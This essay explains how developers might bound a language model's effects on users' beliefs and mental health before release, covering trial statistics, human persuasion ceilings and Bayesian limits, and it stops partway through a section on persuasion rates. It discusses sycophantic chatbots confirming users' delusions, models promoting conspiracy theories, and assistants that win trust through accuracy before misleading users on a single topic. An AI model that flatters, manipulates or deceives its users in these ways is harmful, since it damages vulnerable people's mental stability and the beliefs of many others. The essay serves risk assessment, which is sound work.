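# Bounding the Effects of AI on Human Beliefs, Emotions and Mental Stability Before Release

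## What is to be bounded, and why no ready model supplies the answer

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text and can hold a conversation. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots built on them for work, for questions about illness or politics, and sometimes for company. These conversations can change what a person believes or create an emotional attachment, and some users have reported serious mental breakdowns after long use. Before releasing a new model, a developer therefore needs some idea of how large such effects could become. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most capable models commit to assess.

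One way to answer is with an upper bound, a value that the effect does not exceed, at a stated level of confidence, if stated assumptions hold. Calculating this bound requires first specifying which effect it concerns.

### Persuasion, manipulation and destabilising effects

Persuasion here means any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does, whether by a doctor explaining test results or by a swindler. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this broad sense and divides persuasion by method. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the listener can examine. Harmful manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is harmful manipulation that deliberately creates a false belief. Some writers reserve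 "persuasion" for the rational kind, as the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes, so two claims about a "persuasive" model may refer to different kinds of influence.

A manipulative attempt may fail, and *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) points out that honest argument can also end in harm, for example when the listener lacks important information. Akbulut and colleagues separate propensity (how often a model tries manipulative means) from efficacy (how well it succeeds in changing people). In their experiments, the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict success. A developer who shows that a model rarely manipulates has therefore not bounded how much it changes people, and a bound on belief change has to cover honest argument as well.

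A destabilising effect is a worsening of a person's mental state, such as delusion, mania, dependence or suicidal thinking. It can happen without anyone intending it. For example, a model that tends to agree with its users (which researchers call sycophancy) may confirm a delusion that a user already had. Psychiatry has no agreed criteria for these cases. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) uses "AI psychosis" for the onset or worsening of any adverse psychological symptoms after intense or prolonged use, including mood disorders and emotional dependency. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) uses "psychosis" only for psychotic symptoms, mostly delusions, and "LLM-associated psychological destabilisation" for the whole range from mild shifts to overt illness. It uses "associated" because nobody has yet established that chatbots cause the illness. Researchers who applied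 these two definitions of psychosis to the same users would count different numbers of cases.

### A small shift in many people and severe harm to a few

Suppose a chatbot shifts every user by 2 points on a 100-point scale of agreement with some policy. Hardly any user would notice, yet the shift could decide a close referendum. Now suppose it has no effect on 9,999 users in 10,000 but drives one into a delusion, moving that person by 80 points on a 100-point scale of conviction. The average effect is 80/10,000, or 0.008 points, which no practicable trial could detect. We can learn almost nothing from an average about the tail of the distribution, the small share of people in whom the effect is far larger than average.

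Much of the evidence about the tail so far consists of reports. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts sent to a support group by affected people or others close to them. Clinicians found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 accounts (55.1%), and four accounts described a suicide. Everyone in the sample had chosen to report harm, and Morrin and colleagues warn that the figures do not show how common such harm is or what causes it.

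OpenAI's own estimates at least have a denominator. Au Yeung and colleagues report that in 2025 the company estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. It also estimated that 0.15%, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. An unknown share of these people would have been just as ill without the chatbot.

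The two kinds of effect need different methods. A trial with a few thousand people can measure an average shift. To bound how often a rare harm occurs, researchers have to observe far more people and also find out how often it occurs without AI. They cannot induce the harm in an experiment, which Akbulut and colleagues say would not be defensible.

### How a trial measures an average effect

In a randomised trial, researchers decide at random who is exposed to the AI behaviour being studied. In an invented trial with 2,000 people, they randomly assign 1,000 to talk with a chatbot that argues for a policy. The other 1,000, the control group, talk with the same chatbot about gardening. Afterwards everyone rates their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100. The control group averages 50 and the persuasion group 54, so the average effect is 4 points. Without a control group, the researchers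 could not tell the chatbot's influence from that of the week's news. Random assignment also makes the groups alike in every other respect, apart from chance differences.

Studies can report the same result in several units. If the share of people scoring above 50 rises from 50% to 56%, the increase is 6 percentage points, or 12% in relative terms. The standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary. If it is 25 points in this trial, the 4-point effect is 4/25 = 0.16 standard deviations. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pools experiments this way, using a variant called Hedges' g.

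A trial with another 2,000 people would have given a slightly different result. The standard error measures how much the result would vary between such samples, and here it is 25 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 1.12 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, from 1.8 to 6.2 points. If researchers ran many such trials and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average effect.

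*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports a real trial with the same structure. Of 5,198 participants, some talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, while a placebo group watched an unrelated video. The chatbot raised support by 0.363 points on an index built from five-point questions (standard error 0.027, 95% interval 0.31 to 0.42). Support for the tuition policy itself rose by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, the effect on the index was 0.206 points, a little over half its original size.

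What these numbers can bound depends on how participants were exposed to the chatbot and what the control group saw. Everyone in the chatbot groups was given the conversation, whereas outside a trial, as Chen and colleagues stress, a voter has to receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. A comparison with people who watched a placebo video on another subject measures the whole effect of the conversation. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave their control group information cards that already leaned to one side, so their figures measure only what the chatbot adds to slanted reading. Treating them as the whole effect would set the bound too low.

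### Best estimate, upper bound and decision threshold

In the invented trial, the best estimate, meaning the most likely size of the effect, is 4 points. The upper end of the interval, 6.2 points, can serve as an upper bound. An analyst who cares only about the upper side can use 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96, which gives a one-sided 95% bound of 5.8 points. A decision threshold is the largest effect that the developer, or a regulator, is willing to accept. No trial can produce this number, and it is best set before the results come in.

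If the threshold is 5 points, the best estimate lies below it and the upper bound above it. The trial has not shown that the model exceeds the threshold, but a developer who promised to stay under it cannot yet claim to have done so. With 20,000 people and the same average result, the standard error would fall to 0.35 and the upper bound to 4.7, which is under the threshold, even though the model would be just as persuasive as before.

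A confidence interval accounts only for chance in how people were chosen and assigned. If the chatbot's instructions were weak, or the participants were more sceptical than future users, the true effect after release could be well above 6.2 points. An upper bound for a released product therefore always depends on assumptions that the trial did not test.

### Why no general law sets the limit

An engineer can calculate the most energy a battery could release without testing it, because energy is conserved. Nobody has found a quantity in conversation that limits its effects on people in the same way. The number of words doesn't, because one sentence from a doctor can change a person's plans more than a thousand advertisements.

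People differ in how AI affects them. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment in which patients consulted a chatbot before seeing a physician. The chatbot changed treatment decisions mainly where the physician was receptive to what patients brought to the visit, and much less where the physician emphasised professional authority. The average effect describes neither group well. The differences are starker among people who became seriously ill. The cases in *Lost in Delusion* (2026) include an adult with bipolar disorder who was in hospital with psychosis after heavy AI use, and a 30-year-old with no earlier psychiatric incidents who developed grandiose delusions. The second had slept very little and exchanged over 1,400 messages in 48 hours. So the outcome may depend on dose (how intense the AI's behaviour is) and exposure (how often or how long a person meets it) as well as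 on prior vulnerability, and case reports cannot separate these factors.

People also adapt over months of use. Some may learn to discount a chatbot's flattery while others come to rely on it, and a single laboratory session would show neither change. Among the accounts collected by Morrin and colleagues that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months.

Chatbots are also difficult to test because each message depends on what the user has just written, whereas a television advertisement is the same for every viewer. Au Yeung and colleagues propose that this dependence creates "bidirectional belief amplification", in which the user shapes the model's replies turn by turn and the replies in turn shape the user's beliefs. The mechanism's role in illness is still hypothetical, but even without it, testers see only a sample of the conversations that a model could have. They cannot fill this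 gap from knowledge of the program. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), even developers often cannot explain a model's behaviour or show that a given failure will not occur.

Research on older media supplies useful effect sizes but little theory that predicts them. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that a writer can make, such as telling a story or stressing losses over gains. The average differences were small, and a writer could not rely on them. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, examined a large archive of tests that political campaigns had run on their own advertisements. They found that common theories of what makes an advertisement persuasive had limited predictive power, which varied with the context.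 AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* describes a study of 172 political messages in which campaign professionals and ordinary people both did barely better than chance at picking the effective ones. The small effects in this research are a reason to doubt that chatbots have extraordinary powers, but they don't set an upper limit on chatbots' effects, because the messages studied were fixed texts and advertisements that could not reply.

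### Perceived and actual persuasiveness

Because trials are slow, evaluators have often asked people how convincing a message seems and used the ratings to measure its persuasive effect. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI's risk assessment of its o1 model for relying on such ratings, and note that perceived effectiveness rarely correlates with actual effectiveness. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the evidence, also warns that readers may rate a message as very persuasive without changing their own opinion.

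Ratings can correlate with change among readers of the same message and still be a poor guide to which message changes readers more. For example, readers might give message A an average rating of 7 out of 10 and move by 2 points, while readers of message B give it 6 and move by 5. Within each group, the readers who gave higher ratings may have moved further, but a researcher who relied on that correlation to find the stronger message would pick A, even though B moved its readers more.

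Ratings by a language model are no more reliable. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, asked eight models to judge replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. The models' agreement with the people's own verdicts ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some models accepted too many arguments and others rejected too many, so evaluators can't correct for a consistent bias in one direction.

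Even genuine change comes in different kinds that do not always rise and fall together, so developers have no single quantity called persuasiveness to bound. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that instructing a model to supply information about an issue was among the most effective strategies for changing attitudes but the least effective for changing behaviour. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared how nine automated tests of persuasion ranked the same fifteen models. The average rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical order, and one model came first on two tests and last on another. Refusals lowered the agreement by about a quarter, because a model that declines a task scores zero on it, however persuasive it could be.

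### Writing a claim that evidence can test

No result could refute the claim that "the model is not dangerously persuasive." A testable version has to specify six things: the outcome, the population, the exposure, the duration, who directs the model, and the level of confidence. The outcome must include a comparison, because an effect is a difference from some baseline. Who directs the model matters because an assistant may behave quite differently under a campaign's secret instructions to win votes than under its maker's default settings. For a claim about the worst case, testers use maximum elicitation, which means prompting or training the model to have as strong an effect as possible, so that they don't underestimate what it can do.

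A hypothetical company is about to release an assistant to 100 million weekly users. It wants one bound on changes in belief and another on psychiatric harm, and it fills in the six elements as follows.

| Element | Belief bound | Psychiatric-harm bound |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Average shift on a 0–100 scale of agreement, compared with people who discussed an unrelated topic | Episodes of psychosis, mania or suicidal crisis that need emergency care, beyond the number expected without the assistant |
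| Population | Adult users | All users, including people with earlier illness and minors who get past age checks |
| Exposure | One conversation of up to 30 minutes on a contested policy | Ordinary use, including the heaviest |
| Duration | Measured at once and again after a month | The first 12 months |
| Who directs the model | An outside client who wants the strongest possible effect | The user, under default settings |
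| Confidence | 95% | 95% |

The belief claim is that, with 95% confidence, one conversation of up to 30 minutes shifts adult users' agreement with a contested policy by no more than B points on average, both immediately afterward and a month later, even when the assistant is instructed to persuade as strongly as possible. A trial could show this to be false. The claim does not cover daily use over a year, which needs a separate claim because we cannot assume that the effects of successive conversations add up, or that they level off.

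The psychiatric claim is that the assistant causes no more than H additional episodes per 100,000 users in its first year. If H were 1, the limit would allow 1,000 additional episodes among 100 million users, but a year-long trial with 20,000 users would include an average of only 0.2. Any additional episodes would also occur against a large background. At the rates OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, about 70,000 of the assistant's users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in any given week, whether or not the assistant contributed.

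## Using the strongest known human influence as a ceiling

A developer cannot watch 100 million people for a year before releasing a product to them, but researchers have measured some attempts by people to change one another's minds. If the most successful of these attempts moved people by a certain amount, the developer can argue that a chatbot, which also works through conversation, will move them no further.

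To build such a bound, an analyst first chooses a reference class, which is a set of past influences similar to the one in question. The analyst then looks for the largest well-measured effect in that class and converts it to the outcome, exposure and duration in the claim. Finally, the analyst argues that the AI has no advantage that would let it exceed the human result. Most of the uncertainty lies in the choice of class and in this argument, because data on human persuaders cannot by themselves show what an AI will do.

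### What election campaigns have achieved

Campaigning is the best-measured class of human influence. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns and added nine new ones. In a typical experiment, a campaign contacts randomly chosen voters by mail, telephone, advertisement or a visit. The average effect in the 40 earlier experiments was 0.13 percentage points for contact in the last two months before a general election, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that a campaign persuades about one voter in 800, and their most optimistic reading is one in 175. The nine new experiments, on doorstep conversations, also averaged about zero.

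They attribute the result to the party label, which gives most voters all the information they want, and to the rival messages voters have already heard. Effects were larger in primaries and ballot measures, which have no party label. When campaigns contacted voters more than two months before a general election, the average effect was 2.13 points in experiments that measured the effect immediately. In those that measured it later, the average was −0.59, which is indistinguishable from zero.

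The table applies these figures to the invented company. It assumes that all 100 million users can vote and that each has one contact as effective as those in the chosen class.

| Precedent | Best estimate (percentage points) | Upper end of 95% interval | Votes moved at the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | 0.13 | 0.55 | 550,000 |
| General election, early contact, measured at once | 2.13 | 4.45 | 4.45 million |
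| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 5.03 | 5.03 million |
| Primary election | 4.51 | 10.42 | 10.42 million |
| Largest single estimate (a primary candidate visiting voters) | 42.3 | 79.54 | 79.54 million |

The ceiling in the bottom row is about 145 times the one in the top row, although every figure comes from the same review of the same activity. The bottom row also shows why the procedure requires a well-measured effect. The interval for the candidate's visits runs from 5 to 80 points, which implies a standard error of about 19. An experiment that imprecise would produce an estimate of 19 points or more about one time in six even if the visits had no effect. An analyst who searches dozens of experiments for the largest result will therefore tend to pick one that chance has inflated.

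A ceiling based on an average can be too low. The upper limit of 5.03 points applies to the average ballot-measure campaign, and an unusually effective campaign can exceed it. One canvass on collective bargaining had an estimated effect of 6.5 points.

The ballot-measure ceiling is too low for the invented company's belief claim, which concerns people's stated agreement after one conversation. In the trial by Chen and colleagues, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for a tuition policy by about 13 percentage points, more than twice the ceiling. Those participants were answering a survey, with no opposing campaign to argue back, so the ceiling may still hold for votes in a contested campaign.

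### Deep canvassing, fraud, high-control groups and coercion

The closest human precedent for a chatbot's conversation is deep canvassing, in which a canvasser asks about the voter's own experiences and listens without judging. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) cites field experiments in which long conversations with canvassers durably changed political attitudes. A ceiling based on deep canvassing would therefore be higher than the general-election average and apply for longer. The paper also cites a study in which skilled, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. This makes it unclear which feature of deep canvassing changes attitudes, so an analyst cannot tell whether a chatbot has more of it.

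The ceiling for fraud depends on whom the analyst counts. Suppose a swindler sends a million messages, 500 people reply, and 50 of them lose their savings. The success rate is 0.005% among the people contacted but 10%, or 2,000 times higher, among those who replied. An assistant's users are more like the people who replied, because they have already chosen to talk. Analysts can rarely calculate either rate in real cases, because many victims never come forward and nobody outside the fraud knows how many approaches failed.

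High-control groups, often called cults, regulate their members' beliefs, friendships and daily routine. Some recruits give up careers and families, which shows that sustained human influence can reorder a whole life. A ceiling on severity set that high rules out almost nothing. These cases also don't show how often such influence succeeds, because researchers cannot assign people to a cult at random, and those who join may already have been looking for something similar. Cults can also surround a recruit with approving people and keep critics away, whereas a chatbot can only talk, though it can do so at any hour.

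Coercive persuasion means changing the beliefs of someone who cannot leave, through confinement, threats or exhaustion. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* notes that MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War research on controlling minds with drugs and other means, had little success, but adds that the programme may not have been carefully run. Even if it was, its failure is weak evidence that milder influence has a low ceiling, because prisoners know that their captors are enemies and have every reason to resist, whereas people who consult an assistant have usually come for help.

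An analyst can narrow the choice of reference class by matching it to the elements of the claim. The company's belief claim concerns one conversation under a client's instructions, which resembles deep canvassing and ballot-measure campaigns. Its psychiatric claim covers a year of use that nobody directs, and none of these precedents fits that well. The company should also choose its classes before looking at their ceilings and report the ceiling from each plausible class, because otherwise it can get almost any bound it wants.

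### A television broadcast outside its precedents

In December 1997, Japanese television showed an episode of the cartoon *Pocket Monsters* (Pokémon) in which red and blue-green light flashed 12 times a second for about four seconds. *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy* reports that 685 children had seizures. *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* reports that 76% of the cases that reached hospital were first seizures. If the same share held for all 685 children, about 520 of them had no earlier seizure that could have alerted their parents to the risk.

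Four years earlier, a British commercial had caused seizures in three viewers. An analyst who used that incident as the ceiling for a single broadcast would have set it too low by a factor of more than 200, although the comparison is rough because the two audiences may have differed greatly in size. *Pediatric epilepsy in the screen society* (Gómez-Galán, Marchese and Vetri, 2026) recounts that two researchers had described the main features of television-induced seizures by the 1970s, including the flicker rates that trigger them. Specialists therefore knew of the danger, even though past cartoons had given no warning of it. An analyst should also look for precedents that share a mechanism with the new product, even if they come from another medium.

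A test screening might have missed the problem. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* gives an often-cited estimate that one person in 4,000 has the condition. At that rate, 78% of screenings for 1,000 people would include nobody with it. The guidelines note that people can be photosensitive without ever having encountered a stimulus that causes a seizure. Sensitivity may also depend on the stimulus, since a 1998 study of the broadcast, summarised in *Photo-Dependent Reflex Seizures*, suggested that deep red flicker can reveal it in healthy young people.

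Broadcasters then restricted the stimulus. Guidelines now bar flashes faster than three per second and flashes that cover more than a quarter of the screen, and *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* links their introduction to a fall in seizures from Japanese television. Newer devices fall outside those limits too. Gómez-Galán and colleagues point to short videos, virtual-reality headsets and illuminated building fronts, whose stimuli the writers of broadcasting codes had not foreseen.

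The broadcast shows that the absence of an effect from earlier programmes is weak evidence that a new one won't cause it. This evidence is especially weak when the new material is unlike anything people have seen before, such as images that a computer has optimised to provoke a response. The broadcast is not evidence that words could have an equally sudden effect, because a seizure is a reflex that requires no understanding.

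### Reasons to expect a ceiling near the human range

"Superpersuasion" is a common name for an ability to change minds far beyond that of any human. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known forecast of it on X on 24 October 2023, US time (Benzinga, *ChatGPT Creator Sam Altman Raises AI Anxiety With Latest Prediction*). He predicted that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (University of Birmingham, *Super-persuasive AI*), and added that the consequences could be very odd. Two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover.

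Sceptics reply that words may carry too little information for a chatbot, however intelligent, to steer a stranger precisely. At 250 words a minute, a person reads about 7,500 words in half an hour, and a text chatbot cannot see whether the reader has frowned or stopped paying attention. This is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot could control behaviour in detail, such as by making any chosen person perform any chosen act. A chatbot could still cause a large change, since one sentence can be enough to alter someone's plans. The sceptics' argument also weakens with time, because half an hour a day for a year comes to about 2.7 million words, along with everything the user has revealed in return.

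One study of written messages seemed to find a ceiling of this sort. Bocconi University reports that even modest open-source models were about as persuasive as the largest models and humans. However, the researchers had not tuned the messages for persuasion, and the university cautions that tailoring and conversation might shift the limit.

A second argument comes from evolution, and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier is one of its best-known defenders. Our ancestors gained by persuading others and lost by being easy to fool, so natural selection should have left few simple tricks that work on everyone. *Risks from AI persuasion* accepts this argument for short encounters with people the listener does not trust. It adds that such persuasion has small effects in American politics, which agrees with the campaign experiments.

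Natural selection could prepare people only for situations that their ancestors met and that affected survival or reproduction. A false belief about a distant tax policy would have affected neither. Evolved caution also consists largely of judging whom to trust, and people who judge this way will trust a source that has been right many times. The argument would therefore fail for an assistant that was accurate for months and then misled its user on one subject. Long trials would support the argument if they found that users remained as sceptical of a familiar assistant as of a stranger.

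A developer's bound has to cover everyone who uses the product, including people who are already close to a dangerous act. It also has to cover influence that works over months in small steps, none of which looks extreme to the person taking it. Some people hold that talk cannot make a contented person commit certain acts, such as killing a relative. That is very probably true of a short message to an average person, but a single well-documented case in which a chatbot led a previously stable person to such an act would refute the general claim. It would be little evidence of how often this happens.

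### Advantages that human persuaders lack

An AI may know far more about its target than a canvasser does, and Burtell and Woodside (2023) warned that systems could combine personalised persuasion with ongoing relationships. Working America, the canvassing organisation in Kalla and Broockman's experiments, provides some evidence that such knowledge helps. Early in the 2016 campaign, it ran trials to find out which voters could be persuaded. Scholars Strategy Network (2017) reports that in one state, choosing voters this way brought 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing them by polls and intuition, about ten times the upper limit for ordinary general-election contact. However, the gain came from finding the right people, not from tailoring the message to each of them. If people differ little in which arguments convince them, knowing more about each person will not help much.

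An assistant can also build a record of being right. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes one that gives correct answers wherever the user can check them, until the user also relies on it for answers they can't check and lets it filter the news. A doctor or a trusted friend has the same advantage, but rarely on every subject at once. People may still trust an assistant with recipes but not with politics. Only a long trial could show whether accuracy on everyday questions makes users more willing to accept advice on contested ones.

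Running many copies of an AI model increases its total effect without changing its effect on any one person. If a human adviser sways the votes of 1 client in 100 and sees 1,000 clients, 10 votes change. An AI assistant with the same success rate and 100 million users would change 1 million votes. Rival systems arguing for opposite sides could cancel much of this effect, as rival campaigns do, but a slant that one model has in every conversation would not cancel in the same way. A ceiling on the effect per person therefore does not limit the effect on a country.

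Developers could also train a model on more conversations than any person could hold. *Risks from AI persuasion* calculates that $100 million, at $20 an hour, would pay for about 30 million ten-minute chats. The canvassers whom Hackenburg and colleagues recruited had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, roughly one three-thousandth of that number. People's answers straight after a chat are easy to collect, but a model optimised for them may learn to win polite agreement. Follow-up surveys would take longer but give better feedback.

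Honest argument alone might be enough to persuade people. An assistant that understands medicine, tax law and a user's circumstances may find a course of action that benefits both the user and whoever directs the assistant. It can then persuade the user with true evidence, which people have less reason to resist. This approach is unavailable when the two sides' interests conflict. It is also weaker when the user cannot check the evidence, and so cannot tell an honest expert from a confident liar.

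### What remains of the human ceiling

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was a few percentage points more persuasive in text conversation than elite debaters and professional canvassers. AI has therefore already passed the ceiling set by the best human persuaders tested in this setting. For a single written conversation, results from human experts are now a lower bound on what a capable model can achieve, and can no longer serve as an upper bound. The idea that evolution has brought human persuaders close to the maximum fails in this setting. The argument that AI cannot control behaviour in detail still holds, because a lead of a few points on a survey scale is far short of the ability to make anyone do anything.

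How far the result extends beyond experiments is disputed. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, distinguishes the median person, the median professional, the best humans and genuinely superhuman persuasion, and places current systems between the first two. He gives more weight to the modest effects visible in the world than to experiments he considers contrived. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder. But visible effects depend on what the systems can do, how many people have tried to use them for persuasion, and whether those people could reach an audience. The company's belief claim assumes a client who wants the strongest possible effect, so it cannot rely on such clients being rare.

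The strongest human influences work over years, through partners, parents, teachers and religious communities. Nobody has shown that an AI can match them, and the effect of the single conversations studied by Hackenburg and colleagues had mostly faded when the researchers asked participants again five to ten months later. Daily use over years is untested. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a hypothetical AI companion that, after some months, influences its user's opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would, and that succeeds with about half of the people who try it. If all 100 million of the company's users tried it, about 50 million would be influenced that strongly. The company could use this as a planning scenario but not yet as a bound, because good data on how much partners change each other's opinions are hard to find.

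## Limits derived from theory and from minimal assumptions

The record of human persuasion shows only what persuaders have achieved so far. A limit could also come from the listener, because someone who weighs evidence correctly will not believe just anything. Economists have worked out how far a speaker can shift such a listener's beliefs. Statisticians have studied the related problem of how much we can conclude from a trial while assuming almost nothing about the people it failed to observe.

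### A prosecutor and a rational judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants the right verdict. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Without further evidence, she would acquit everyone. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but must report the result honestly. An investigation that always found the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases.

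A less precise investigation gets the prosecutor more convictions. Suppose that, out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Each of these 60 defendants then has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

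No investigation can lead the judge to convict more than 60 defendants. At least half of those she convicts must be guilty, because otherwise she would have acquitted them, and only 30 defendants are guilty.

### The general limit

The same reasoning applies to any claim. Before a conversation, a listener gives the claim some probability p, called her prior. If she correctly applies Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, her probability afterwards will equal p when averaged over everything the speaker might have said. Otherwise she could predict which way the conversation would move her, and should already have changed her belief. *Martingale Score* (2025), which tests language models for this property, treats it as the defining feature of Bayesian rationality.

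Now let s be the probability that her belief ends at some level t or higher. Those outcomes contribute at least s × t to the average, and the others contribute at least zero. So s × t cannot exceed p, which gives

s ≤ p/t

For the judge, this is 0.30/0.50 = 60%. If a listener at first gives a claim a 1% chance of being true, the probability that they will come to think it at least 50% likely is at most 0.01/0.50 = 2%, however eloquent the speaker is.

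This average covers cases in which the claim is true as well as cases in which it is false. A tighter limit holds for false claims. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on a claim by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the message would appear if the claim were true than if it were false. When the claim is false, the ratio averages at most 1, so the odds do not rise on average, and the same reasoning gives

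s ≤ [p/(1 − p)] ÷ [t/(1 − t)]

With p = 1% and t = 50%, this is 1/99, or about 1%. If all 100 million of the invented company's users initially gave a false claim a 1% chance of being true, the assistant could lead, on average, about 1 million of them to think it as likely to be true as false.

Longer conversations do not raise either limit. Even if the speaker plans to stop as soon as the listener's belief reaches t, her belief when the conversation ends still averages p. The limits apply to each claim separately, so an assistant that argued for 50 claims, each with a prior of 1%, could leave a user believing one of them on average.

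### Listeners who misjudge the speaker

The calculation assumes that the listener applies Bayes' rule correctly and knows how the speaker selects what to say. The second assumption can easily fail. If the prosecutor could secretly repeat a test until it pointed to guilt and report only the last result, the judge would convict everyone. Users likewise rarely know what instructions a chatbot is following.

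Experiments can check this condition by randomly assigning a model to argue for or against the same kind of claim. Because the random assignment reveals nothing about the truth, a listener who understood it would not move towards the model's side on average, and if the claims were mostly false, her belief in them would tend to fall. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that belief in conspiracy theories rose by 13.6 points when a model argued for them and fell by 12.1 when it argued against them, although about 91% of the theories were false.

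The fall in belief could fit a rational listener, but the rise does not. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, prove that when two people disagree, each should roughly expect more informative evidence to bring the other closer to her own view. Someone who knew the theories were false would therefore expect good evidence to lower other people's belief in them. The participants may still have reasoned well from a mistaken premise, for example that the model was arguing for the better-supported side.

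In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly but assumes the chatbot is impartial. The user starts at 50% on a factual question and talks with the bot for 100 rounds. In each round, a sycophantic bot picks or invents the evidence that best supports the opinion the user has just given. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became at least 99% sure of the false answer. The limit for false claims implies that a user who knew exactly how the bot chose its replies would become that sure of the false answer in at most 1 conversation in 99.

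Warning the simulated users that the bot might be sycophantic greatly reduced the number who became deluded, but the number was still higher than with an impartial bot. Restricting the bot to true statements also helped users who had not been warned. For warned users, however, the truthful bot was more dangerous than the one that could make things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect. Chandra and colleagues regard an ideal reasoner as the most robust user we could expect, which would make the simulated rates of delusion a minimum for real people. But real users can ignore a chatbot or stop talking to it, so their rates may be lower.

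A chatbot that only agrees with users doesn't push them all toward the same belief, which limits its total effect. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) model a chatbot that generates examples to fit whatever hypothesis the user states. They prove that the average belief across users stays at the prior, even though each user grows more certain. In the long run, a suspicion with a prior of 1% becomes near-certainty in about 1% of users, which is within the p/t limit. A chatbot following a client's instructions would push all users the same way, which could move the average. The limit is therefore least reliable for the company's belief claim, which assumes a client is giving the chatbot instructions.

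People also make errors when they update their beliefs. Suppose a listener counts every piece of evidence twice, perhaps because a chatbot repeats it in different words. The prosecutor can then win convictions in 76% of cases instead of 60%. The table shows the highest probability of reaching the threshold for several priors.

| Prior | Threshold | Correct updating | Correct updating, claim false | Evidence counted twice |
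|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 60% | 43% | 76% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 11% | 40% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 1.0% | 11% |
| 1% | 90% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 4.3% |

The error matters most where the original limit was lowest. For a claim with a prior of 1% and a threshold of 50%, it raises the limit more than fivefold. An analyst who knew the exact error could recalculate the limit, as in this example, but people make different errors. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) shows that no single updating rule yields the speaker's best strategy in every situation, so a developer cannot choose one model of human error and treat its limit as general.

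### The share of people whom a message persuades

A different approach starts from data and assumes nothing about how people reason. The persuasion rate is the share of people who take an action because of a message, among those who would not otherwise have taken it. DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced the measure in 2007 to study how Fox News affected voting. *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, a follow-up chapter, estimates that the channel persuaded 4 to 8 percent of its audience to vote Republican.

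Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, give a precise definition. If everyone in the treatment group receives the message and it turns nobody away from the action, then

persuasion rate = (share acting with the message − share acting without it) ÷ (1 − share acting without it)

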